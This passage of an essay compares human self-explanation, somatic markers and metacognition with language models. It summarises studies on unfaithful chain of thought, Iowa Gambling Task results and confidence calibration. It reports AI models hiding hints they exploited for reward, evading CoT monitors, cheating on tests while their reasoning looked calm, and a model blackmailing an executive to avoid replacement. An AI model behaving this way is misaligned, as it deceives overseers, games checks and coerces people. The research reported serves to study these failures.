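If the match holds, models, like people, should explain themselves more accurately when they have some access to the real cause of their behaviour. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues tested this in *Self-Interpretability* (2025). They trained GPT-4o and a smaller version to make choices according to randomly generated weights for attributes such as the size of a flat, without stating the weights. The models could then report their weights with some accuracy, and further training in reporting made the reports more accurate. The arithmetic example therefore shows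 only that a model can invent its account of itself.

### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

A chain of thought also looks like an explanation, and researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can test faithfulness without looking inside the model by giving it a reason to change its answer and checking whether the written reasoning mentions that reason.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts either by making (A) the correct option in every solved example or by suggesting an answer. These cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points, but only one of 426 explanations supporting the biased answer mentioned the cue. One question asked whether it was plausible that the footballer Wayne Rooney "shot from outside the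 eighteen". Without the cue, the model linked the phrase to the 18-yard box and answered yes. When the correct option in every example was (A), the model chose (A), "implausible", and wrote that the phrase probably belonged to American football or golf. As with the stockings, position influenced the choice, but the explanation cited quality.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If $A_0$ is the answer without the hint, $A_1$ the answer with it and $h$ the answer it points to, the quantity of interest is

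$$F = \Pr(\text{reasoning admits using the hint} \mid A_0 \neq h,\ A_1 = h).$$

Some answers would have changed to $h$ by chance, so the researchers corrected for this. After the correction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. One hint was a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned using this hint 41% of the time and R1 19%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

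These rates don't measure confabulation, because reasoning that omits a hint may contain nothing false. A model might also have learned to leave out hints that it represents as the reason for its answer, which would be closer to concealment. The Rooney case is stronger evidence of confabulation because the model made a false claim about football to support its answer.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues found similar cases without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. Reasoning models can therefore look unreliable when researchers count the hints they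 fail to mention, but rarely contradict themselves in this way.

### When the written steps do the work

A more basic problem with the comparison to the interpreter is timing. The patient's left hand had already pointed to the shovel when he explained why, so his explanation could not have caused the choice. A language model writes its chain of thought before its final answer and can use it to reach that answer. If the model needs the written steps to solve a problem, as with the rearranged cups, they cannot be only an explanation made up afterwards.

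Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether a model's final answer depends on its written reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the answer changed. How much the answer depended on the written steps varied greatly from task to task. On some tasks it hardly changed, which suggests that it was largely determined before the model wrote the steps.

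Most hints in the faithfulness tests are so easy to use that a model can copy the suggested option without writing anything about it, so those tests are likely to find omissions. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR used harder hints that a model had to work through a calculation to use. The reasoning then almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). When a task was hard enough to require written steps, models struggled to hide what they were doing without substantial help, such as detailed instructions for avoiding detection.

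Written steps can be useful and still mislead, because a model may work towards an answer it has already been given. Lindsey and colleagues saw Claude 3.5 Haiku handle similar problems in three ways. When a problem needed the square root of 0.64, the model computed the steps it wrote down. When the problem needed the cosine of a large number, which the model could not compute, it wrote that it had used a calculator and gave a value, but there was no sign of a calculation inside the model. When the user added that they had got 4 by hand, the model worked backwards from 4 to find a cosine that would produce it, then presented that value as a step towards the answer. Only the invented calculator and the backwards step resemble confabulation, and a reader could not have distinguished them from the genuine calculation by the text alone.

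## Somatic markers and the argument from the missing body

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex can make false memories feel right. It can also badly impair a person's decisions, and in the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio cited patients with this damage to argue that reasoning depends on emotion. Some researchers now extend his argument to language models, which have no body and therefore, they say, none of the gut feelings that guide people. This view is almost the opposite of the claim that models have only a fast system, since it implies that models can reason but lack an important part of intuition.

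### Patients who reason well and choose badly

Damasio (1996), in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, describes people who had been intelligent and successful before their brain injuries. Afterwards, they planned their days badly, chose unsuitable friends and partners, and lost money and social standing. They still scored normally on tests of intelligence, memory, language, attention, working memory and logic, and they could use their social knowledge in the laboratory. But they expressed and felt little emotion in situations that would once have moved them.

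Damasio explained both changes with a single mechanism, the somatic marker ("soma" is Greek for body). When a situation turns out well or badly, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex stores a link between that kind of situation and the emotional state that came with it. When a similar situation arises, the link reactivates that state while the person recalls the relevant facts. Someone who once lost their savings to a charming business partner might feel uneasy on meeting another. The feeling acts as an alarm or an incentive if the person notices it, but it can bias the choice even if they don't, for example through dopamine.

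Markers support reasoning by quickly ruling out some options and favouring others, which leaves fewer to compare. Damasio suggested that without them, all the options seem about equally good, and the person has to work through the consequences of each. Choosing then becomes slow and error-prone, though some patients choose impulsively or at random instead. He also thought markers might help people hold back a response. If so, a fast, automatic signal contributes to a kind of control that dual-process theories assign to the reflective system.

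Despite its name, the somatic marker theory does not always require a change in the body. In what Damasio called the body loop, the heart, gut or muscles change and the brain registers the change. In the "as-if" loop, the brain's body-sensing areas adopt the same pattern without any change in the body. He believed the body loop came first in evolution and in childhood, but people may now use the as-if loop more often. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey, likewise describes the reactivated emotion as bypassing the body more often than not.

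### The Iowa Gambling Task

Standard tests did not detect what was wrong with these patients, so Damasio's group designed a card game to detect it. The player receives $2,000 in play money and four decks of cards, and tries to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. The game stops after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists the original payoffs card by card, and they add up as follows.

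| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A player who took all 100 cards from decks A and B would lose $2,500, more than the original loan, while one who took them all from C and D would win $2,500.

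In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues summarise their best-known experiment with the game, published in 1997. They interrupted play to ask what players knew, and measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating and is a common sign of emotional arousal. Patients and healthy players both reacted after seeing what a card had won or lost. Healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before a risky choice, and moved towards the good decks. The patients never developed this anticipatory reaction, and kept choosing from the bad decks.

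On average, healthy players had a hunch about the decks by around the 50th card and could explain which were good by around the 80th. Their anticipatory reactions and preference for the good decks both appeared before the hunch. Knowing which decks were bad seemed to be neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding them, since some healthy players chose well without ever working the game out, and several patients worked it out but still chose badly.

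### What the players knew

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players had known more than the original questions revealed. As *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes, they asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result and how many losses to expect in ten cards. A group that answered the original, vaguer questions reproduced the original result. The new questions showed that most players knew a good deal, and knew it earlier than the original questions had indicated. Players reported the better strategy more reliably than they followed it.

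Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis does not require players to be ignorant. The hypothesis is that emotional signals help people act on what they know, whether or not they are aware of the signals. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the skin reactions, patients who understood the game did not have them. This is a fair defence of the evidence from patients, but it gives less support to the claim that the body warns healthy players before they understand the game.

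In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) recorded skin conductance and asked players what they knew about the decks after every ten cards. Players improved after they gained knowledge of the decks, and their improvement did not follow a difference in skin conductance between good and bad decks. The bad decks also have the largest wins and losses, so players in the 1997 study might have sweated before choosing from them simply because more money was at stake.

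Another explanation is that the patients have trouble reversing what they have learned. Deck B pays $100 on each of its first eight cards and gives its first penalty on the ninth, so players have reason to like it at first and must later change their minds. Bechara and colleagues point out that some patients pass simpler reversal tests and still fail the card game, and that many do very well on a card-sorting test whose rule keeps changing. In the game, patients leave a bad deck after a loss, but they return to it sooner and more often than healthy players.

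They also answer that reversing a habit needs a stop signal, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. That makes the hypothesis harder to test, because if every signal that stops a response counts as a marker, a failure to reverse can no longer count against it. Low scores are also ambiguous, since damage to a different frontal area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, can cause them by impairing working memory.

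In *The somatic marker hypothesis*, a critical review of the evidence, Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006) noted that the hypothesis can be read in several ways and needed more empirical support. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* adds that healthy players vary widely in their strategies, and that it remains unclear whether the emotions come before or after the choices. It also defends Damasio against critics who assume that markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a 2025 review, is harsher, and considers the evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions overwhelming. It describes the somatic marker as a bodily response to something the brain has already evaluated, which would make the bodily step seem unnecessary.

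The strongest evidence still comes from the patients, who choose badly despite adequate knowledge and have blunted emotions. Their cases support the idea that good choices need some signal of what is good or bad for the chooser, but give much weaker support to the idea that the signal has to come from the body.

### From the missing body to bad judgement

Damasio co-wrote the fullest version of the argument about AI, *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Neuron*). The paper is about language models that take in images or video as well as text. Kadambi and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, acting on the world through a physical or simulated body, from internal embodiment, the persistent modelling of one's own internal state. In animals, internal embodiment includes sensing hunger or temperature, and homeostasis,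 which keeps such variables within the narrow range that life requires. AI researchers have worked on external embodiment but largely neglected the internal kind.

UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual ‘body’* quotes two of the authors on why this matters for safety. Kadambi calls the body a kind of built-in safety system, which registers when a person is uncertain or depleted. Marco Iacoboni says that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors, resist manipulation or behave consistently. Together with Damasio's theory, their case amounts to this:

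1. Good judgement needs signals that mark some options as better or safer than others.
2. In people, these signals come from a body that has to keep itself alive.
3. Language models have no such body.
4. Therefore, language models lack these signals, which makes them overconfident or unsafe.

The first premise has reasonable support from the patients, and the third is true. The second is disputed even for people. But the conclusion would not follow even if all three were true, because a different system might obtain the signal in another way than people do.

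The conclusion also concerns a different symptom from the one Damasio's patients had. They made choices that went against what they knew, but they were not notably overconfident about facts. A theory that explains those choices does not straightforwardly predict that a chatbot will state a wrong date with too much confidence.

### Dots that look like a person

Kadambi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a perceptual test. A point-light display replaces a human figure with about a dozen dots at the main joints, and people easily recognise the figure. Google's Gemini 2.0 misidentified one such image as a constellation. Some other Gemini models recognised the figure, but rotating the image by 20 degrees disrupted all three models tested on the rotated version, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

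A companion benchmark, *Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025), used 228 moving displays, 158 showing one person and 70 showing two people interacting. For single figures, models chose the right description from three options about 34% to 41% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing and 93% for humans. The human score came from only two people, and the models received eight small consecutive frames from each clip, which probably cover a brief part of the movement.

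These results show a weakness in models from 2025, but they are poor evidence that a missing body caused it. Newborns can recognise point-light figures too, as the researchers themselves say, and newborns have very little experience of moving around. Later versions of Gemini recognised the upright figure, although they had no body either. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and architectures to fix such failures. More importantly, the test measures whether a model can see a person in some dots, and a model could make good or terrible choices whatever its result.

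Their proposals address choice more directly. Models or robots would have internal variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect what the system finds rewarding. One proposed benchmark would require an agent to keep these variables stable by resting or finding food, even when that conflicts with its task. Another would link agents' internal states to test whether the agents help each other. In earlier research, simpler learning agents behaved prosocially only when such states were linked.

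According to UCLA Health, the variables need not copy human biology and could track uncertainty, confidence or processing load. If a variable that tracks uncertainty can serve some of the body's functions, the argument from the missing body depends largely on whether models already compute such variables.

### Language models play the card game

Language models' results on the Iowa Gambling Task count against comparing them to Damasio's patients, who do badly at it. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the task to five models and 120 people. They reworded the instructions and changed the payoffs so that the models could not simply recall the published game. All five models chose the good decks more often than the people did. Most of the models came close to standard mathematical strategies for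 balancing exploration against known rewards, and these models also learned faster than people.

The researchers then fitted a learning model to the choices. All five language models chose the option with the best record more consistently than people did, and all except GPT-4o reacted more strongly to losses. The language models' choices were therefore sensitive to bad outcomes, but these results do not identify what produced that pattern.

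The result is less damaging to Damasio's theory than to its extension to models. A language model can learn from earlier cards only if the results stay in its context, so it has a perfect record it can use to estimate each deck's average. A person has to remember 100 wins and losses, and a gut feeling might usefully summarize them. The models therefore show that a player can do well at this game without a body, but not that a person could, or that models would choose as well without a record to add up.

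A second game gave the argument more support. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, one of ten red or blue boxes hides a coin. The player sees how many boxes there are of each colour, picks a colour and decides how much to bet. The models almost always picked the more common colour. People picked it less reliably, but they adjusted their bets much more, betting about 25% of the possible amount when the split was close and far more when it was lopsided. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini bet around 90% whatever the odds, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually bet less than 30%.

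Whether a flat 90% is bad judgement depends on what a loss means. Suppose a win pays as much as a loss costs, and the chance of picking the right colour is $p$. A bet of $s$ points then gains on average

$$p s - (1-p) s = (2p-1)s.$$

A bet of $s$ points on the more common colour gains $0.2s$ on average when the boxes are split six to four, and $0.8s$ when they are split nine to one. Both averages are positive, so a player who only wants the highest average score should always bet as much as possible, and o4-mini and R1 did achieve the highest totals. But if a player repeatedly bets a share of everything they own, their wealth grows fastest in the long run when that share is $2p-1$, where $p$ is the chance of winning. This is 20% at six to four and 80% at nine to one. People's bets look more like those of this second player, who could lose everything by betting too much.

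### Emotion vectors and choices

Some of the best evidence on whether models have evaluative signals comes from their internal activations. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. The resulting vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. For example, their activity changed when the researchers raised a user's reported painkiller dose from safe to dangerous.

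The researchers then asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to rate higher, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to rate lower. The researchers then steered with a vector only on the text about certain activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain means that an activity previously chosen over another half the time would be chosen 77% of the time.

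This is the closest known match to a somatic marker's function, since the signal was attached to a particular option and changing the signal changed the choice. The match is limited because the model only stated preferences and made no decisions with consequences.

In another experiment, an AI assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Across six versions of the scenario, the "desperate" vector also tended to be more active in those that led to more blackmail, even before the model began its reply. This early activity is somewhat like the skin reaction before a risky card, although six versions are too few to establish a general pattern.

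The effects were not always visible in what the model wrote. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when Sofroniew and colleagues suppressed "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. In one of the strengthened runs, the written reasoning seemed calm while the model produced code that exploited the tests.

These experiments refute the claim that a system without a body has no evaluative signal, at least for this model. They also reverse part of the safety argument, because some of the dangerous behaviour came from strengthening an emotion-like signal. Similarly, Bechara and colleagues noted that patients without normal emotional reactions make better decisions than healthy people on certain tasks, so an emotional signal has to suit the situation to be useful.

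### An artificial gut feeling

In *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, Glover (2026) tried to recreate Damasio's distinction between knowing and feeling in Gemma 3 1B, a very small Google model. Glover used a sparse autoencoder to record the emotional features active while the model read about a good or bad experience. When a similar situation came up, the system added part of that pattern back into the model's activations.

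The decision test was much simpler than the Iowa game. The model had to choose between a blue path, where earlier travellers had suffered injuries and delays, and a red one, where they had arrived safely. It strongly preferred blue, and also whichever path came first. The table shows how often it chose the safe path, out of 40 answers in each condition.

| | No emotion vector | Emotion vector |
|---|---|---|
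| No description of past journeys | 20% | 22% |
| Description of past journeys | 52% | 80% |

The vector made a difference only when the model also had the facts, as Damasio's theory would predict. A simpler explanation is that any strong disturbance could have weakened the model's preference for blue and given the description more influence. The disturbance was large, since about half the responses turned into unrelated stories. The result without a description doesn't rule out this explanation, because nothing in that condition would have pushed the model towards red. A better control would combine the description with an irrelevant vector of the same strength.

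In a separate test, the model continued stories set in safe or threatening places, with the vector at a quarter of that strength. The vector alone made the model distinguish more sharply between the two kinds of place, according to blind ratings by Gemini 2.5 Pro. A written description of past events had a larger effect, and adding the vector to the description brought no further improvement.

### Stakes, homeostasis and feeling

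The as-if loop weakens the argument from the missing body, since it lets a brain mark an option as bad while the body does nothing. A defender can reply that the brain first learned the patterns it uses from a real body, which language models never had. The models' emotion vectors are active in similar ways in the base model and the finished chatbot, which suggests that they come mostly from pretraining on text by people with bodies. These vectors encode general knowledge of how emotions affect behaviour, whereas a somatic marker records how things turned out for one individual.

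The emotion vectors also don't seem to form a lasting state. Sofroniew and colleagues found that they follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, and that the same vectors are used whether the emotion belongs to Claude, the user or a character in a story. A person who gets terrible news stays sad while reading something cheerful, whereas a model can use attention to retrieve the news and activate the same concept again, which may produce consistent behaviour without any continuing mood. The researchers found no evidence of a lasting state, though their methods could have missed one.

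They also found nothing like homeostasis. During a long programming session, the "desperate" vector became more active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. This slightly resembles a body running low on energy, but Claude was reasoning about a limit on its session, and reaching that limit would end the task without damaging the system. Kadambi and colleagues argue that signals from the body are especially important because an animal dies if certain variables leave their normal range. The steering experiments involve no comparable stakes for the model.

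The experiments also leave open whether models feel anything. Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour that emotion concepts help to cause, and they make no claim about experience. Knowing that the signal exists and what it does may be enough to predict a choice. But if feeling is what makes an outcome matter to the chooser, as the argument from the body suggests, outcomes would not matter to a model that has the signal without the feeling.

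### Endless choosing

Damasio's theory predicts that without markers to make one option stand out, a person compares the options for too long, or gives up and chooses badly. Reasoning models sometimes keep checking after they have found the right answer, which at first looks like the same problem.

The model's internal signals suggest a different cause. In transcripts from Claude's training, the vectors for "unsettled", "paranoid" and "hysterical" were highly active while the model repeatedly checked the same answer. In one case, it stated that its final answer was 22 words, checked, restated the answer more emphatically, and checked again. Damasio's patients deliberated without an emotional signal to guide them, whereas the model's representations of unease were strong, so its behaviour has more in common with anxious checking.

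This evidence is biased because Sofroniew and colleagues selected transcripts in which the vectors were most active. Models may often recheck their answers without any such activity, and the vectors may only reflect words in the text that express worry. Training that rewards correct answers and doesn't penalize length could produce rechecking by itself. Steering towards "calm" during these episodes would help distinguish the explanations. If the model stopped sooner and was right as often, the unease would be part of the reason it keeps checking.

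The patients' other symptom, choosing badly despite knowing better, has a partial match in the programming experiments. With "calm" suppressed, Claude wrote that it might be supposed to cheat, and then wrote code that cheated. It recognised what it was doing and went ahead anyway, as the patients did with the bad decks. But the researchers produced this behaviour by changing an emotional signal the model already had, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models choose badly because they lack such signals.

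## How metacognition is measured in people and models

Metacognition, a term John Flavell introduced in the 1970s, is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. In 1990, Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens distinguished ordinary thinking, such as trying to recall a name, from a higher level that receives information about that thinking and can change its course. A student who realises that she hasn't understood a chapter is monitoring her thinking, and if she rereads the chapter as a result, she is also controlling it. A reflective system needs monitoring to recognise that its first answer is doubtful, and control to replace that answer.

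AI researchers use "metacognition" more loosely than psychologists do. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note that the word often refers to any revision of a model's output, including revision prompted by outside feedback. But a model that revises whenever a user tells it to may be unable to tell which of its answers were wrong. Psychologists' methods are more demanding because they compare judgements about answers with the accuracy of those answers.

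### Feelings of knowing and the cues behind them

Someone who can't recall the capital of Australia may still be sure they would recognise it in a list. This is a feeling of knowing, and an experimenter can check it with a multiple-choice test. A judgement of learning comes earlier, when a person has just studied something. In the usual procedure, described in *The Self-Reference Effect in Metamemory and the Role of Beliefs*, participants study items, rate from 0 to 100 how likely they are to retrieve each one later, and then take a memory test.

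Both kinds of judgement predict memory better than chance. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people infer from cues that a memory is present, rather than inspecting the memory without fully retrieving it. People feel that they know an answer if the words in the question are familiar or fragments of an answer come to mind easily, even if the fragments are wrong. They also expect to remember words better when they see them in larger type, although type size makes little difference to memory. Such inferences can still be accurate, as long as the cues usually accompany good memory.

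*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) applies Koriat's classification of cues to chatbots. Intrinsic cues come from the material, such as how hard a type of question usually is. Extrinsic cues come from the circumstances, such as a word's position in a list. Mnemonic cues come from the person's own processing, such as how easily an answer came to mind. Cash and colleagues argue that chatbots almost certainly have intrinsic cues, which they can learn from text, but almost certainly lack mnemonic ones because they have no feelings.

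The second claim depends on whether a mnemonic cue has to be felt. If a cue only has to be a by-product of producing an answer, the spread of a model's probabilities over possible tokens is an obvious candidate. Experiments would then have to test whether the model uses that information.

### Calibration and sensitivity

Confidence ratings can be good in two different ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. The most common measure is expected calibration error, which *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) defines by sorting answers into $M$ bins according to their confidence. In each bin $B_m$, the researcher takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, then averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its share of the $n$ answers:

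$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

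Suppose two models each get 70 of 100 questions right. The first always says it is 90% confident. Its calibration error is $|0.70 - 0.90| = 0.20$, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison is a tie. The second says 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong, so its calibration error is

$$0.7 \times |1 - 0.95| + 0.3 \times |0 - 0.85| = 0.29.$$

The second model is worse calibrated, but its AUROC is 1.0. A user who knew this pattern could accept the answers rated 95%, reject those rated 85%, and never be misled. The first model could become perfectly calibrated by always giving 70% confidence, but its ratings would still not help the user decide which answers to trust.

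Calibration error also depends on how researchers bin the answers. If all of the second model's answers went into one bin from 80% to 100%, the bin's average confidence would be 92% and the model's calibration error would drop to 0.22, even though its answers and ratings had not changed.

AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. A model then has strong evidence for most of its right answers, and its few mistakes are mostly borderline cases with low confidence. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people detect faint signals, offers a way to correct for this. Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. Let $H$ be the share of true statements it calls true and $F$ the share of false statements it calls true. Its ability at the task is

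$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. With $H = 0.84$ and $F = 0.16$, $d'$ is about 2.

The corresponding measure for confidence is meta-$d'$. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer, who uses the same evidence for both the answer and the confidence rating, would need to produce the model's ratings. If $d'$ is 2 and meta-$d'$ is 1.2, the ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ is 0.6, so the ratings contain less information than the evidence behind the answers allowed. A ratio of 1 means that confidence captures all of that evidence. A ratio above 1 means that confidence reflects information that did not influence the answer, as when a person notices a slip just after making it.

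A ratio reliably above 1 would therefore be good behavioural evidence of a separate check on the answer, while a ratio of 1 can occur without one. Research reviewed by Liu, Gani and colleagues found ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92 for the confidence that models state, and about 0.85 to 1.05 for confidence calculated from token probabilities. The two ranges come from different models and tasks, but neither clearly indicates extra information. The ratio also relies on assumptions about the evidence and works best when there are only a few possible answers. The choice of measure can matter a great deal, since AUROC and the ratio ranked the models in exactly opposite orders in one experiment in the survey.

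### Estimating a score before and after a game

In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a measure of the probability that a model knows an answer, and showed that models could predict which questions they would get right. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) extends the idea to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, but finds that they are systematically overconfident.

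Cash and colleagues compared chatbots with people on five kinds of question. In one experiment, based on the game Pictionary, both groups guessed what quick sketches showed. After five practice sketches with the answers revealed, they predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. After guessing those 20, they estimated their score again without seeing the answers. Another experiment used the same procedure with 22 two-option trivia questions. The table gives the average scores and estimates.

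| | Right | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 sketches** | | | |
| People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| **22 trivia questions** | | | |
| People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |

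Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, yet after trying them all it raised its estimate of its score from 10 to more than 14. Cash and colleagues conclude that chatbots largely fail to learn about their own performance from experience, which they see as a sign that chatbots lack mnemonic cues. The players got no feedback in the main round, so the experiment measured whether they could judge how well they had done from doing the task alone.

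People and models differ less than this conclusion suggests. People's average error in estimating their scores shrank significantly in only one of the three experiments that measured it before and after the task. On the trivia questions, their average estimate fell below 11, the score they could expect from guessing. Haiku's estimates improved in both of its experiments. The failure to learn from the task is therefore clearest in ChatGPT and Gemini.

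The chatbots did at least as well as people at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In 28 comparisons of AUROC, a chatbot scored higher than people in 10 and lower in four, with no clear difference in the rest. People scored 0.79 on the sketches but 0.50 on the trivia questions, which is no better than chance. Sonnet scored 0.65 on the trivia questions. These comparisons are less certain than they look because repeated runs of one chatbot resemble each other more than different people do.

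### Predicting success when failure is costly

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave models feedback. They offered each model nine contracts in a row to write a short program, each paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. The model estimated its chance of success, accepted or declined, and learned the result of each contract it accepted. If the chance of success is $p$, accepting earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ dollars on average, so it is worthwhile only when $p$ is above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to solve each one. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, and a model that accepted only those it could complete would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

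Some models learned to be more selective. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of them, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. Sonnet had become more cautious, which let it profit from its existing ability to tell which tasks it could solve, though that ability had not improved. Every model still predicted success more than half the time on average, even though about half the tasks were beyond it.

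The models' choices were approximately rational given their own estimates, so their main weakness was in monitoring rather than control. But Barkan and colleagues turned off written reasoning in this experiment, because a reasoning model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances of success. This may have made the models' estimates less accurate.

Another experiment allowed reasoning and used 499 multi-step software problems. Ten models estimated their chance of success after each tool call. Barkan and colleagues expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with each problem, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose faster on problems they would eventually solve than on those they would fail, so their sensitivity improved at first and then declined. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.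 The reasoning models were no better than the others at estimating their chances.

Models can give overconfident estimates for reasons other than poor monitoring. Training may have rewarded them for reporting success, so a model could exaggerate its chances even if it had some internal signal that the work was failing. In the contract experiment, though, the models' stated confidence strongly predicted which contracts they accepted, which suggests that the ratings weren't just a way to sound positive.

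### Choices in place of ratings

Stated confidence is limited as evidence of metacognition in models, because they are trained on many examples of people saying how sure they are and could produce plausible ratings without monitoring anything. Researchers who study animals can't use verbal reports, so they may instead let an animal skip tests and check whether it skips the ones it would have failed. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach to models.

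In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's correct answers. The prompt includes a record of how the teammate did on earlier questions. In a separate test, Ackerman measured which questions the model could answer by itself. If the model monitors its own knowledge, it should give the teammate the questions it would get wrong itself.

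Many of the models did this to a small extent. After Ackerman controlled for signs of a question's difficulty, such as its topic and length, the correlation between getting a question right and choosing to answer it was never above 0.3. The choice correlated more strongly with how evenly the model's probability was spread over the possible answers, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. This suggests that the choice depended partly on some internal signal related to that spread, which is evidence that models have something like a mnemonic cue.

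Surface features of the question often mattered as much or more, and sometimes they misled the models. Several models passed more often on factual questions that needed a number, although they were better than average at those. Ackerman counts the use of such cues as an alternative to introspection. According to Koriat, people use them too, so relying on them doesn't make a model unlike a person.

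Poor control can also lower a model's result in the game. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, GPT-5 most of all, and some models delegated too little even when their teammate had a perfect record. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. The prompt says that the model's earlier answer, which is not shown, was wrong and asks for a different one. A comparison version says instead that the answer was lost. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best achieved about half of the possible increase. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the only models whose success on both sets of questions did not fit any of the simpler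 strategies Ackerman considered, such as choosing at random.

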